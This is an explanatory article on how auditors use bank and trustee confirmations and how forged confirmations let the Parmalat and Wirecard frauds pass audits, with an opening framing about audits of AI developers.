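# Forged bank confirmations at Parmalat and Wirecard, and what they teach about evidence that AI developers control

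## What is a bank confirmation, and why do auditors rely on it?

A bank confirmation is a written reply from a bank to an auditor, stating what a company holds there. Auditors use it to check that the cash in a company's accounts is real. The check failed at Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, and Wirecard, a German payments company, whose collapses in 2003 and 2020 were among Europe's largest. Both companies reported billions of euros in cash that did not exist, and their auditors accepted letters confirming it. These failures are relevant to any audit in which the organisation being audited supplies or passes on the evidence, which includes most audits of artificial intelligence (AI) developers.

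### What an audit promises

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an independent auditor gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or falsehoods big enough to change what a reader of the accounts would decide. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence that stops short of certainty. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt. The IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) states that management and those who oversee it have the primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud. The auditor must plan and perform the audit to get reasonable assurance that fraud has not materially distorted the statements as a whole. An auditor can therefore miss a fraud without having done anything wrong,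 though this is harder to argue for a missing billion than for an inflated expense claim, because a billion is material in almost any company.

Auditors break each reported balance into separate claims and test each one. Existence is the claim that a reported asset is real. Suppose a company reports €200 million at a bank on 31 December. If the bank holds only €2 million, the existence claim is false. If the bank holds the full €200 million but the company has pledged it to a lender, the existence claim is true, but the claim about the company's rights to the money is false.

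An auditor can count the boxes in a warehouse but cannot count a bank deposit, because a deposit is a debt that the bank owes its customer. The authoritative record of that debt is in the bank's books, while the company's own ledger shows only what the company has entered, so the auditor asks the bank to confirm the balance.

Auditing standards rank evidence by the same reasoning. Under *AS 2310* (2023), the confirmation standard of the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), evidence from a knowledgeable external source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. The managers who would gain from an inflated balance also control the internal records, while a bank keeps its own books and usually has no stake in the figure. German standards use the same ranking. The German parliament's inquiry into Wirecard appointed accountants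 from Rödl & Partner to examine the working papers of Wirecard's auditor, EY. Their report, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), ranks a company's internal memo below a third party's confirmation. In EY's own planning slides for the 2016 audit, management's statements also carried less weight than outside evidence and needed separate support.

An outside source deserves its higher rank only if it knows the answer, it has no reason to lie, and its answer reaches the auditor unaltered. The auditor therefore has to judge the whole evidence channel, which is the path a piece of evidence takes from its source to the auditor, including who chose the source, who sent the request and who carried the reply.

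### The procedure, step by step

Under AS 2310, the auditor must choose which balances to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies. The company's internal auditors may help only with other parts of the work. If the company chose the balances, it could steer the auditor towards its genuine accounts.

The form of the request also affects how reliable the evidence is. A request can state the balance and ask the bank to agree, or it can leave the figure blank for the bank to fill in. A clerk can sign a printed figure without looking anything up. The PCAOB notes that blank forms may give more reliable evidence but may also draw fewer replies, because they are more work. A "negative" request asks for an answer only if the recipient disagrees. The PCAOB does not accept negative requests alone as sufficient evidence. If no reply comes, the auditor can't tell whether the balance is correct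 or nobody opened the request.

The next step is choosing the confirming party, the person or institution that will be asked to reply. This party has to know the facts, and the auditor must weigh anything that casts doubt on its objectivity or willingness to answer. If the company picks the confirming party, it can put forward an accomplice, or an honest person who knows only what the company told them.

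A false address can make a bank confirmation worthless, even if the auditor handles every later step properly. ISA 505, the international standard on confirmations, in the text published by Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, requires the auditor to determine that requests are properly addressed and carry return details for a direct reply. Copying the address from the company's files doesn't verify it. If the company controls the mailbox, the auditor can post the letter personally, receive the answer directly, and still be corresponding with the forger. The auditor can reduce this risk by finding the address independently, for instance through a public register or the bank's head office.

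The auditor then sends the request, because a company entrusted with sending it could change, divert or discard it. The company still has to be involved, since banks owe their customers secrecy. IWW's *Saldenbestätigungen*, a German practitioners' article from October 2020, explains that someone with signing authority over the account has to authorise the request, which gives management a chance to refuse. The ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, written for British accountants, explains that if management does refuse, ISA 505 requires the auditor to ask why, look for evidence that the reason is valid, reconsider the risk of fraud and try other procedures. If the refusal is unreasonable, or the other procedures don't produce adequate evidence, the auditor must raise the matter with those who oversee management and consider what it means for the audit opinion.

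The reply must come straight back to the auditor. The PCAOB lists signs that someone may have intercepted or altered it:

- it comes from an address other than the one on the request;
- it carries no signature or other identification of the confirming party;
- it includes no copy of the original request or e-mail chain.

When a reply goes to anyone other than the auditor, the auditor must ask the confirming party to send it again directly. If no direct reply arrives, the auditor must treat the request as unanswered. A purely oral answer also counts as no reply. ISA 505 likewise requires an auditor who doubts a reply to gather further evidence to resolve the doubt.

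A reply can lose its value as evidence if it passes through the audited company before reaching the auditor, as happened in the audit of Wirecard's 2014 accounts. EY's investigators had been unable to establish whether PayEasy, a Philippine business partner of Wirecard, was properly registered and where it was based. An e-mail from PayEasy about its registration went to Wirecard's chief operating officer, who forwarded it to the chief financial officer, who forwarded it to EY, all within 31 minutes. Rödl & Partner classed the e-mail as evidence supplied by Wirecard itself and found no sign in the papers that EY had checked it.

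After receiving a genuine reply, the auditor compares it with the company's books. Auditors call a difference an exception. Some exceptions are innocent, such as a payment that left the company on 30 December and reached the bank on 2 January. Others reveal a false balance or a weakness in the company's controls, and the auditor generally needs outside information to tell which kind it is. If the auditor accepts only the company's own explanation, the audit is again relying on internal evidence. An exact match is also weak evidence against forgery, because a forger who works for the company knows the figure in the ledger and can copy it.

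If no reply comes, the auditor should follow up with the confirming party and then turn to alternative procedures. For cash, the PCAOB gives the example of viewing the account directly on the bank's secure website. For money that customers owe, the auditor can look at later payments or shipping documents. A dishonest company has most to gain at this stage, because it can supply its own documents in place of the missing reply. In the 2014 audit, EY asked customers of a Wirecard subsidiary to confirm €11.3 million of debts and got replies covering only 10% of the sum. For the rest, it accepted internal notes from Wirecard's chief operating officer. For a larger debt, owed by PayEasy, EY traced a payment of €23.0 million, noted that the payer was an unknown third party, and recorded no further work on it. Rödl & Partner concluded that neither the notes nor the payment had made the audit more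 certain.

### Which rules apply, and since when

ISA 505 governs how auditors use confirmations, but it does not require them to confirm cash. When the IAASB published a draft of the current standard in 2007, it explained that it had chosen not to require confirmations in any particular circumstance. It reasoned that a good reply depends on the confirming party taking the request seriously, which the auditor cannot control, and that a blanket rule would make auditors send requests even when they had reason to expect nothing useful back. This is a fair point about uncooperative recipients, but the IAASB's choice leaves a lot to the judgement of an auditor working to a deadline.

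Wirecard's audits should be judged by German standards rather than ISA 505. Rödl & Partner did not apply the international standards because, for 2014 to 2018, EY had referred only to the standards of the IDW, the German institute of public auditors. The most relevant are PS 300, on audit evidence, and PS 302, on confirmations by third parties (*Bestätigungen Dritter*). PS 302 left some room to do without a bank confirmation. The IWW article advises that where a company has limited dealings with a bank, the auditor can examine whether PS 302 permits waiving the confirmation without the gap counting as an obstacle to the audit. This advice implies that auditors normally asked the bank.

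American rules on confirming cash have become stricter. The PCAOB adopted AS 2310 on 28 September 2023 and says the Securities and Exchange Commission approved it on 1 December. It applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. It replaced a standard that, according to the PCAOB (2023), was more than 30 years old and had changed little. The old standard required auditors to confirm what customers owed but not what banks held, although most auditors were confirming cash anyway. Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, said the difference made no sense, in remarks reported in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Modernizes Audit Standard for Confirmation*.

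For cash that a third party holds, the auditor must now either confirm it with the holder or get reliable evidence by directly accessing information that a knowledgeable external source maintains. Some banks, for example, offer read-only access to balances and transactions. Direct access replaces the letter, but the auditor still has to choose the right source and reach it without going through the company. Where neither method is feasible, the PCAOB lets auditors use indirect evidence for customer debts but not for cash.

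AS 2310 also covers intermediaries, the firms that carry requests and replies electronically. The auditor has to understand the intermediary's safeguards against interception and alteration, establish that they work, and find out whether the company could override them, for example through ownership or a contract. If it could, the auditor should not use that intermediary. The notice of the new rule in the Federal Register (2023) cites continuing inspection findings on confirmations, and enforcement cases that included some where auditors failed to keep control of the process.

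The IAASB (2025) also revised ISA 240, the international standard on fraud, in July 2025. The new version has a sharper "fraud lens" for assessing risks and clearer requirements for what auditors do when they find or suspect fraud. It takes effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so it will first apply to calendar-year companies in their 2027 accounts. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 240*, revised in March 2026, and the Australian version that the AUASB (2025) adopted have the same start date. Confirmations are one of the tools auditors can use under such a standard. Under the existing Irish rules, for instance, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 505* (2018) notes that an auditor may design confirmation requests specifically to respond to a risk of fraud.

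### What an escrow account adds

In an escrow account, also called a trust account, a trustee holds money for someone else. In house sales, for example, a neutral party often holds the buyer's money until the deeds change hands.

Holding money in escrow changes who can authorise the bank to confirm it to an auditor. With an ordinary account, the company is the bank's customer, so the company authorises the bank to reply and the bank reports what it owes the company. With an escrow account in the trustee's name, the trustee is the customer. The bank owes the money to the trustee, and the trustee owes it to the company under a separate agreement, so the bank may have no record of the company. Under the Swiss bankers' association's rules (SBVg, *Bestätigung Geschäftsbeziehung*), a bank issues a confirmation on its customer's instruction. The customer may limit what the bank confirms, and the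 bank must then mark the letter as incomplete. For escrowed money, the trustee gives that instruction and may set those limits.

An auditor who writes to the trustee therefore gets a balance confirmation, which is like a bank confirmation but comes from a third party other than the bank. The trustee knows first-hand what rights the company has under the escrow agreement. But when it confirms that the money exists, it is passing on what the bank is supposed to hold, and the auditor has heard nothing from the bank itself. The auditor also has to check the identity, address and independence of the trustee, which the company may well have chosen. Rödl & Partner's *Addendum II* (2021) points out that confirmations from trustees and banks normally give account numbers. The auditor can use the number to ask the trustee to instruct the bank to confirm that account directly.

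## How did a forged Bank of America letter get past Parmalat's auditors?

At the end of 2002, Parmalat's group accounts showed €3.95 billion in cash and securities in an ordinary account at Bank of America in New York. The account was supposedly held by a Cayman Islands subsidiary, Bonlat Financing Corporation, with no trustee involved. It did not exist, and a genuine reply from the bank would have shown this. Bonlat's auditor, Grant Thornton's Italian member firm, relied instead on a forged letter.

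### Why Parmalat needed cash that did not exist

Calisto Tanzi founded Parmalat near Parma in 1961 and built the business by selling long-life milk. In the 1990s the company borrowed heavily and bought food businesses around the world. Lewis Kaplan, a federal judge in New York, handled many of the American lawsuits that followed Parmalat's collapse. Kaplan (2009), in *Bondi v. Grant Thornton International*, records that Parmalat raised more than €14 billion from debt and equity markets and that its workforce grew from 1,217 to 36,356 between 1990 and 2003.

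The expansion lost money. Parmalat announced total net profits of €1.513 billion for 1990 to 2003 but lost €3.694 billion, according to *Food Holdings Limited v. Bank of America Corporation*, a 2010 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, sued Parmalat after the collapse. Its *First Amended Complaint* of July 2004 alleges that about €350 million went to businesses of the founder's family, the Tanzis, between 1997 and 2003.

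Parmalat could keep borrowing only while its lenders didn't see its losses. According to the SEC, it moved losses and uncollectable debts into shell companies that it controlled and that had no real business. The shells balanced their books by recording invented assets and trades, including a $620 million sale of 300,000 tons of milk powder to Cuba. A Parmalat subsidiary in Chile did supply the Cuban importer, but investors alleged that its contract covered only 7,000 to 8,000 tons a year (Kaplan 2009, *In re Parmalat Securities Litigation*). At that rate, the invented sale would have taken about forty years to supply.

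An invented sale first enters the books as money a customer owes. If the customer never pays, the debt ages and people start to ask about it, which according to the SEC is why Parmalat kept moving such debts to its shell companies. An invented bank balance doesn't age or depend on a customer paying. It also made the group's borrowing look more manageable, and Parmalat could pretend to spend it. In 2003 the company told investors that it had used spare cash to buy back €2.9 billion of its own bonds, and it left those bonds out of its reported debt, although it had bought back none of them.

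Bonlat became the main holder of these invented assets. The SEC alleges that Parmalat created it in 1998 and immediately moved about €1.5 billion of nonexistent assets into it from two older shells. Time's *How It All Went So Sour* reports three older shells and a transfer in 1999. By the SEC's figures, Bonlat's worthless assets were about $2.0 billion at the end of 2001, about $7.0 billion a year later and €8.6 billion (nearly $10 billion) by September 2003. According to the SEC, Fausto Tonna, Parmalat's finance chief until March 2003, admitted that Bonlat's assets were entirely invented. The supposed Bank of America account was the largest of these assets that anyone has described in detail.

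### The letter of 6 March 2003

The letter was dated 6 March 2003 and confirmed what Bonlat supposedly held on 31 December 2002. According to the news article *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?*, Parmalat later said that the letter had been a basis for certifying Bonlat's 2002 accounts. The SEC's *Complaint* (2003) alleges the same and adds that the balance passed from Bonlat's books into the group's 2002 accounts, and then into the half-year accounts that Parmalat showed American investors from August 2003.

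The amount itself should have led the auditors to ask questions. In presentations to investors, Parmalat reported that the whole group held €3.36 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2002, less than the letter attributed to Bonlat alone. Such a gap can have an innocent explanation. For example, any bonds that the group had issued and Bonlat held would cancel out in the group accounts. But an auditor who noticed the gap would have had to find out which securities the bank was supposed to be holding, and the natural way to do that was to ask the bank.

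Press reports describe a crude forgery. Just Food, relaying the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore* in December 2003, reported that the company had apparently used a scanner to copy the bank's logo. The CFO's *Parmalat*, a trade-press account from early 2004, reports that Italian prosecutors confirmed the use of a scanner, and that one executive spoke of orders to take a hammer to a computer containing a bogus Bank of America logo. The SEC alleges that Parmalat forged statements for the account as well as the letter, and Tonna's admission covered the statements. There is little reason to doubt that the forgery came from inside the company.

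How the letter reached Grant Thornton is much less certain. In a widely repeated version of the story, Grant Thornton wrote a request to Bank of America and sent it through Parmalat's own mail, which allowed the forgers to intercept it and answer it themselves. This is plausible, and the rule that auditors must send their own requests is meant to prevent exactly this. But the SEC doesn't mention in either of its complaints who drafted or posted the request. Kaplan's summary of the allegations against Grant Thornton begins only with the reply. According to the complaint he summarises, the Italian firm accepted the letter "directly from Parmalat", and a member of Parmalat's finance department had forged it.

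If that allegation is true, it hardly matters who mailed the request, because a letter handed over by the company would not count as a reply under the current American standard.

However, the allegation comes from an interested party. Enrico Bondi, who took over Parmalat as administrator in December 2003, made it in a lawsuit seeking at least $10 billion from Grant Thornton. The Italian firm never answered his complaint, and the court entered a default judgment against it on liability in 2006, so this point did not go to trial there. Kaplan's 2009 opinion dismissed Bondi's claims against Grant Thornton's international and American firms on other grounds, but an appeals court vacated that ruling in 2012 and sent the case towards an Illinois state court, as *Parmalat Capital Finance Limit v. Grant Thornton International* (Posner, 2014) recounts. Other descriptions of the delivery are vaguer.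 Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole* reports only that Grant Thornton obtained the document at the time of its Bonlat audit, while The CFO says the forged papers were "sent to auditors". Both descriptions fit a letter that was either posted or handed over. Grant Thornton may also have posted a proper request to a false address. The answer is most likely to be in the audit file or the Italian criminal proceedings, and until it is found, the story about Parmalat's mail is best treated as unproven.

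The letter may not have fooled the people who accepted it. In his 2009 opinion in Bondi's case, Kaplan wrote that insiders at Parmalat and its outside auditor devised the misleading transactions together, relying on facts that the defendants put forward and Bondi admitted. Italian authorities indicted two partners of Grant Thornton's Italian firm, and by the time of the opinion a court had sentenced one of them, Maurizio Bianchi. An auditor who knows that an account is fictitious needs a letter only for the file, in case a colleague, a regulator or another audit firm looks. This would help explain how a letter made with an office scanner could support a balance of nearly €4 billion. It would also mean that stricter rules on mailing confirmations would have achieved little at Grant Thornton, because a dishonest auditor can break those too.

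Parmalat had reported false balances for years before this letter. The SEC alleges that the group had no material amount of marketable securities from January 1999 onwards. Yet Parmalat reported €929.5 million of "other securities" for 1999 and €782.2 million for 2000, and it overstated its securities by at least €1.5 billion for 2001 and at least €2.4 billion for 2002. It presumably showed its auditors some document to support each figure. Given Tonna's admission about fabricated account statements, forgery was probably routine by 2003. But the SEC and Kaplan describe only one forged confirmation, the one for 2002, so any claim that earlier ones carried Bank of America's name would be a guess.

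Parmalat had also changed its account of where the money was. In March 2001 it told investors in writing that its cash was in Italy and in subsidiaries in places such as Luxembourg and Ireland, "but in any event within Europe". By the end of 2002 most of the cash was supposedly in New York and belonged to a company in the Cayman Islands.

### Why the group auditor never saw the bank's answer

Grant Thornton's Italian firm was Parmalat's main auditor from 1995 until 1999, when Italian law required the group to change auditors and it hired Deloitte's Italian firm. Such rules are meant to ensure that a new auditor examines old balances without the previous auditor's habits or friendships. But the change applied only to the group audit. According to The CFO, Grant Thornton continued to audit a number of subsidiaries, including Bonlat.

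The investors who sued in New York alleged that this was deliberate. In Kaplan's summary of their claim, Parmalat and Grant Thornton's Italian firm feared that a new auditor would find the fictitious transactions, so they moved the transactions to Bonlat, which Grant Thornton would continue to audit. The allegation rests on what Tonna told the Italian authorities on 23 December 2003. Tonna was under suspicion himself and had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but the dates support his account. Bonlat came into existence and took over the older shells' business in 1998 or 1999, just as the change of auditor was due.

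A group's accounts combine those of the parent and all its subsidiaries. When a second firm audits some of the subsidiaries, the group auditor generally relies on that firm's reports instead of repeating its tests. For Bonlat, Deloitte would have received a balance that Grant Thornton had already certified, and would not normally have examined the letter or contacted the bank itself.

The CFO reports that Grant Thornton, rather than Deloitte, audited up to 49% of Parmalat's assets. It gives no source or year, so the figure is best read as "close to half". The Bonlat account alone equaled about 39% of the €10.03 billion in total assets that the group's main operating company, Parmalat S.p.A., reported for 2002. A group auditor has good reason to ask for the evidence behind an item that large, even when another firm audited the subsidiary. The CFO also reports, citing unnamed "auditor sources",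 that Deloitte did no checks on the supposed Bank of America accounts. Deloitte declined to comment on this but denied negligence and complicity.

Some people at Deloitte did notice that something was wrong. Gumbel's reconstruction, *How It Went Sour* (*Time*, December 2004), found that Deloitte's Malta office questioned a $7 billion transfer between Parmalat companies in an audit report dated 28 March 2003, three weeks after the date on the forged letter. The transfer turned out to be fictitious. Deloitte's partner in Brazil objected to the accounts there so strongly that the matter reached the network's chief executive in New York. Deloitte certified the group's accounts anyway. In its defence, the firm pointed out that the investigation of Parmalat began only after Deloitte's Italian office drew attention to irregularities in October 2003.

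In January 2004, Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reported that investigators believed the use of two auditors had left gaps that made the fraud easier. The new firm was responsible for Parmalat's accounts as a whole, but the old firm still handled the evidence for their most doubtful part. The European Union was by then considering a rule that a single auditor must take overall responsibility for a company's statements.

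### How the account came to light

Investors had wondered for years why a company with so much cash kept borrowing. After the collapse, The CFO quoted Philip Middleton, a banking specialist at the accounting firm Ernst & Young, who said Parmalat supposedly had €3.9 billion on deposit, earning €75 million a year, while it paid €400 million a year in interest on its debts. He asked why it had not used the cash to pay some of them off.

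In early 2003 investors balked at a new bond issue of up to €500 million, and Tonna lost his post in March. His successor, Alberto Ferraris, couldn't understand why the interest bill was so high or why Tanzi would not give him free access to the accounts. Over the summer he had two of his staff look into it discreetly. Gumbel reports that they estimated the debt at €14 billion, more than double the published figure. Ferraris recalls that when he took this to Tanzi, Tanzi replied that eight, 11 or 14 billion was "all the same". Ferraris resigned in November.

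The auditors first openly doubted a different asset, Bonlat's stake in a Cayman Islands investment fund called Epicurum. According to Time, Parmalat had made up the fund to take over some of Bonlat's invented assets because they had grown so large. In October 2003 Deloitte declined to vouch for the value of the stake and refused to approve a gain on a related derivatives contract. The SEC alleges that on 11 November Parmalat's auditor refused to sign off the half-year accounts, partly because the company could not verify about €500 million supposedly in the fund. Parmalat announced that it would cash in the investment, but in early December it said, without explanation, that it could not. It also failed to repay a €150 million bond on the due date and, according to the Taipei Times, paid four days late.

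On 9 December Tanzi and his son Stefano, also a senior executive, met a New York private equity and advisory firm to discuss a buyout. The SEC describes the meeting in its first complaint. One of the Tanzis mentioned a cash shortage, and a representative of the firm remarked that the accounts showed plenty of cash. Stefano answered that the cash was not there and that Parmalat had only €500 million. Luciano Del Soldato, who had replaced Ferraris as finance chief, then joined them. He put the company's debt at €10 billion and said it had never made the €2.9 billion of bond repurchases recorded on its balance sheet.

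Even this confession was incomplete. It implied a total debt of €8.3 billion, made up of the €5.4 billion that Parmalat had reported for 2002 and another €2.9 billion, but the true figure was more than €14 billion. The next day the firm's restructuring specialists told the Tanzis that the firm would stay involved only if Parmalat disclosed these facts publicly. The Tanzis were unwilling, and the firm broke off the talks. A handful of outsiders had thus learned, ten days before the public did, that most of the cash was missing, because one of them had brought up the balance sheet in conversation.

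Meanwhile, Grant Thornton asked Bank of America in writing to verify Bonlat's accounts. *Corporate Governance Failures*, a 2005 article by Storelli in the *Columbia Business Law Review*, adds that the firm did so under pressure from Consob, the Italian stock market regulator. The bank replied with a three-line fax. According to Accountancy Age, the bank said it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and told Grant Thornton that the letter of 6 March was false. Grant Thornton said it immediately informed Consob and the Italian prosecutors.

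Published accounts disagree about when the fax arrived. Storelli dates it to 9 December. *The CFO* puts the bank's warning as early as November in its main text, but its list of key dates has the bank calling the document a forgery on 19 December. Parmalat's statement at the time gave 17 December, as *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?* and the *Taipei Times* reported within days. This date is the most credible because it comes from the company's new management, who had no evident reason to misstate it, and it fits Grant Thornton's claim to have alerted the authorities at once. Either earlier date would mean that Grant Thornton, the regulator or the company withheld the news for a week or more.

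Tanzi had resigned on 15 December, and Bondi was now in charge. On Friday 19 December Parmalat announced that the account did not exist. Its shares fell 66% that day, and its bonds dropped to as little as a quarter of their face value. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on 24 December, and a court in Parma declared it insolvent three days later.

### What one request would have cost

Asking a bank to confirm a balance takes a letter and some staff time. Bank of America's three-line reply removed €3.95 billion from Parmalat's assets, equal to more than half of the group's annual revenue. The SEC alleges that Parmalat had overstated its net worth by about €13.3 billion as of September 2003, so the missing account made up roughly 30% of the overstatement. But no lender would trust Parmalat's other figures after that reply, and investigators found the rest of the overstatement within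 months.

Bank secrecy would have been a weak obstacle to such a request, because Bonlat was not a customer. There is also no sign that the bank would have covered for Parmalat. After the trial in the Food Holdings case, Kaplan found no persuasive evidence that Bank of America had known about the fraud or recklessly ignored it. A genuine request in March 2003 would very probably have brought the same reply that the bank gave in December. Robert Mittelstaedt, then a vice dean at Wharton, said in January 2004 that the auditors should at least have spoken to the bank.

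Asking about Bonlat's assets earlier would have done more good. Bonlat began with about €1.5 billion of invented assets. While Grant Thornton was auditing it, American investors bought $300 million of Parmalat-backed securities in December 1999, about $157 million in June 2001 (to replace part of the 1999 money), $80 million in December 2001 and $115 million in December 2002. Bank of America was among the buyers. It had lent to Parmalat since 1994, and it took $165 million of notes in the financing that began in 1999 because it trusted Parmalat's guarantee. When Parmalat collapsed, the bank was one of its large creditors, and the financial statements it had relied on included €3.95 billion that the bank itself was supposed to be holding.

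## How did Wirecard's escrow balances pass the audits for 2015 to 2018?

Wirecard's auditor, EY, wrote to Citadelle Corporate Services, a real firm in Singapore that supposedly held Wirecard's money as trustee. In March 2016, Citadelle's director told EY that he held no money for Wirecard, which was true. Within days he reversed this, and over the next two years he issued letters confirming as much as €327.5 million at a time. At Parmalat, by contrast, Bank of America had nothing to do with the letter that bore its name.

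### How third-party acquiring was supposed to work

A shop that takes card payments needs an acquirer, a firm that collects the money through the card networks and passes it on to the shop, minus fees. Wirecard was an acquirer, but it lacked licences in some markets. It said that partner firms in those markets processed payments for customers it had referred to them. Wirecard called this third-party acquiring (TPA).

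KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) describes the business most fully. Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, an accounting firm, in October 2019 to investigate allegations in the press. The report covers three partners and the three Wirecard subsidiaries that dealt with them, in Dubai, Dublin and a suburb of Munich. The subsidiaries booked the merchants' fees as revenue and the partners' commissions as a cost, and the partners owed Wirecard the difference. For example, if merchants paid €10 million in fees and a partner's commission was €6 million, the partner owed Wirecard €4 million.

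According to Wirecard's books, the partners paid most of this money to a trustee. The stated reason was security. A card network can reverse a payment, for example when a customer never receives the goods, and the acquirer bears the loss if the shop can't. Wirecard had promised to cover its partners' losses from these reversals, along with any card network penalties, and backed the promise with cash in escrow. In the example, the partner would send the €4 million to the trustee to hold as security, and Wirecard would count it as its own cash.

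The escrow arrangement made some commercial sense, because a firm that guarantees someone else's losses often has to put up collateral, and more business calls for more collateral. KPMG found that the escrow deposits rose roughly in proportion to the revenue from the partners. But the arrangement also let Wirecard report growing profits and cash for years without the money reaching an account in its own name. The partners could also have been protected without a trustee. One of the three held back what it owed Wirecard as security in 2016 and 2017, and moved to escrow only in 2018.

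These partners supplied nearly all of Wirecard's reported profit. KPMG quotes *Financial Times* (FT) articles about an internal Wirecard spreadsheet, in which the three partners contributed €290 million of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in 2016, or 95% of the group's total. One partner handled €4.2 billion of the €62 billion in payments that Wirecard processed that year, and those payments apparently earned more than all the rest. KPMG also found, using Wirecard's own accounts, that the three subsidiaries produced most of the group's operating profit.

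In its audit of the 2014 financial statements, EY could not get proper confirmation of large debts owed to Wirecard. The escrow accounts, which Wirecard supposedly set up in 2015, would also have removed this problem. Once a partner had "paid" the trustee, Wirecard's books showed cash instead of a debt. Parmalat's invented bank balance had offered the same advantage.

By Wirecard's account, the money and the evidence for it moved as follows:

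1. A merchant took card payments and paid fees on them.
2. The partner that processed the payments deducted its commission and e-mailed Wirecard a quarterly statement of what it owed.
3. The partner paid the debt to the trustee, Citadelle.
4. Citadelle kept the money in its accounts at the Oversea-Chinese Banking Corporation (OCBC), a Singapore bank.
5. Citadelle wrote to Wirecard and to its auditors, confirming the balance.
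6. Wirecard entered the balance in its books, and EY compared the books with the letter.

None of these steps required OCBC to tell Wirecard or EY anything.

The early steps were hard for an outsider to check. The FT tried to contact 34 customers whose names appeared in the records for one partner. Eight had shut down before the payments that Wirecard attributed to them, and another 15 said they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard answered that the names were labels, each covering hundreds of real merchants. KPMG asked for a key matching the labels to actual customers for 2016 to 2018 but never received one. It also never received the partners' contracts with merchants or the original transaction data for those years. Without these records, the trustee's letters were the closest thing to evidence that the cash existed.

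### The trustee

R Shanmugaratnam was the director and only shareholder of Citadelle, which did accounting and company-secretarial work, including setting up companies for clients. According to PTI's *Indian-origin Singaporean, Briton deny charges of fraud*, a news-agency report on the opening of his trial in July 2023, he also ran Citadelle's operations and had access to its OCBC accounts. He could therefore have checked whether they held Wirecard's money.

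Shanmugaratnam came to Wirecard through a client, the British businessman James Henry O'Sullivan. *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* (Alkhatib, 2026) summarises court documents in which Singapore's prosecutors describe O'Sullivan as a long-time friend and business partner of Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer. Citadelle provided secretarial services to 30 of O'Sullivan's companies. O'Sullivan introduced Marsalek to Shanmugaratnam some time before July 2015. By Shanmugaratnam's account, Marsalek then asked him to act as escrow agent between Wirecard's companies and O'Sullivan's.

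An escrow agent should be neutral between the two sides, but here one side was a major client of the agent, and a senior manager on the other side was that client's friend. An auditor who asked how Wirecard had found its trustee might have learned this. However, Wirecard could not show KPMG that it had assessed the trustee's finances, reliability or possible conflicts of interest, either before the appointment or from 2016 to 2018. It also had no annual accounts for the trustee.

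Citadelle may also have lacked permission to do the job. The Singapore Police Force's *Update On Investigations Into Citadelle And Senjo* (2021) describes a joint investigation with the country's financial regulator into suspected false documents and a suspected unlicensed trust business. The later convictions concerned only the documents, so the suspicion about the licence remains unproven.

### The denial of March 2016

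According to the prosecutors, EY asked Citadelle on 23 February 2016 to confirm every balance that Wirecard and its subsidiaries held with it on 31 December 2015. Wirecard's accounts showed about €150 million in escrow. EY had so far followed the standard procedure by writing to the party that supposedly held the money and leaving the balance for it to state.

In a report carried by The Irish Times, the FT reconstructed what happened next from documents and from testimony at the criminal trial in Munich. In late March Shanmugaratnam replied in writing that Citadelle had held "no monies of Wirecard AG or any of its subsidiaries" at the end of 2015. In an e-mail on 29 March, which prosecutors presented in court, EY asked Wirecard to "clarify the matter".

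Most of what is known about events inside Wirecard comes from the testimony of Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the Dubai subsidiary. He was both a defendant and the chief witness at the trial, so he had reasons to cooperate and to spread the blame. Bellenhaus told the judges that Citadelle's answer "caused a lot of action" because it could have exposed the fraud. He said Stephan von Erffa, Wirecard's head of accounting, had to deal with it.

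The FT saw von Erffa's e-mailed reply to EY, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on Bellenhaus's word. Von Erffa wrote that the trustee had been referring only to "direct cash", not "trustee cash". He added that EY would "surely" get a second confirmation, since two departments at Citadelle always worked on such things. A senior member of Wirecard's finance staff later told prosecutors that they didn't know what "direct cash" meant. Von Erffa's lawyer and EY declined to comment to the FT. The Munich court had not given a verdict by early December 2026.

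The second confirmation arrived the same day. The FT reports that Citadelle sent it to Wirecard. Singapore's prosecutors say that Shanmugaratnam e-mailed three letters to EY on 29 March and that EY's German firm acknowledged them that day. He may have sent them to both Wirecard and EY. The letters listed three escrow accounts, with balances ranging from €30 million to more than €66 million. According to the prosecutors, Shanmugaratnam copied onto Citadelle's letterhead draft wording that Marsalek had sent him earlier in March.

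The FT attributes the original denial to poor coordination between Singapore, Dubai and Munich, which seems right. The man who issued the denial most likely just answered the question. He would hardly have confirmed the money a few days later if he had meant to expose the fraud, and he would not have denied it in the first place had he received clear instructions.

Von Erffa's explanation was weak on its face. EY had asked a trustee about all the money it held for Wirecard, and a trustee would be expected to hold only money in trust. If "direct cash" meant Wirecard's own deposits, Citadelle had no reason to mention them, because it wasn't a bank. The remark about two departments is also hard to reconcile with a firm whose director, sole shareholder and head of operations were the same man.

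The two replies also deserved different weights. A trustee who confirms a balance becomes answerable for it, and one who denies holding €150 million risks angering his client, so he has reason to be careful with either answer. An innocent mix-up was still possible, but EY now had two contradictory statements from the same source and could not tell from the later one which was wrong. Only evidence from outside the exchange, such as a statement from the bank, could have settled that. EY instead asked Wirecard to clear up the contradiction, which let Wirecard's managers know what the trustee had said while there was still time to change it.

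### The 13 letters

The three letters of 29 March 2016 were the first in a series. The Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026) reports 13 false letters between March 2016 and April 2018, addressed to Wirecard, its subsidiaries and its auditors. According to PTI, the auditors were in Germany and Ireland, and the sums in the letters ranged from €20 million to €328 million.

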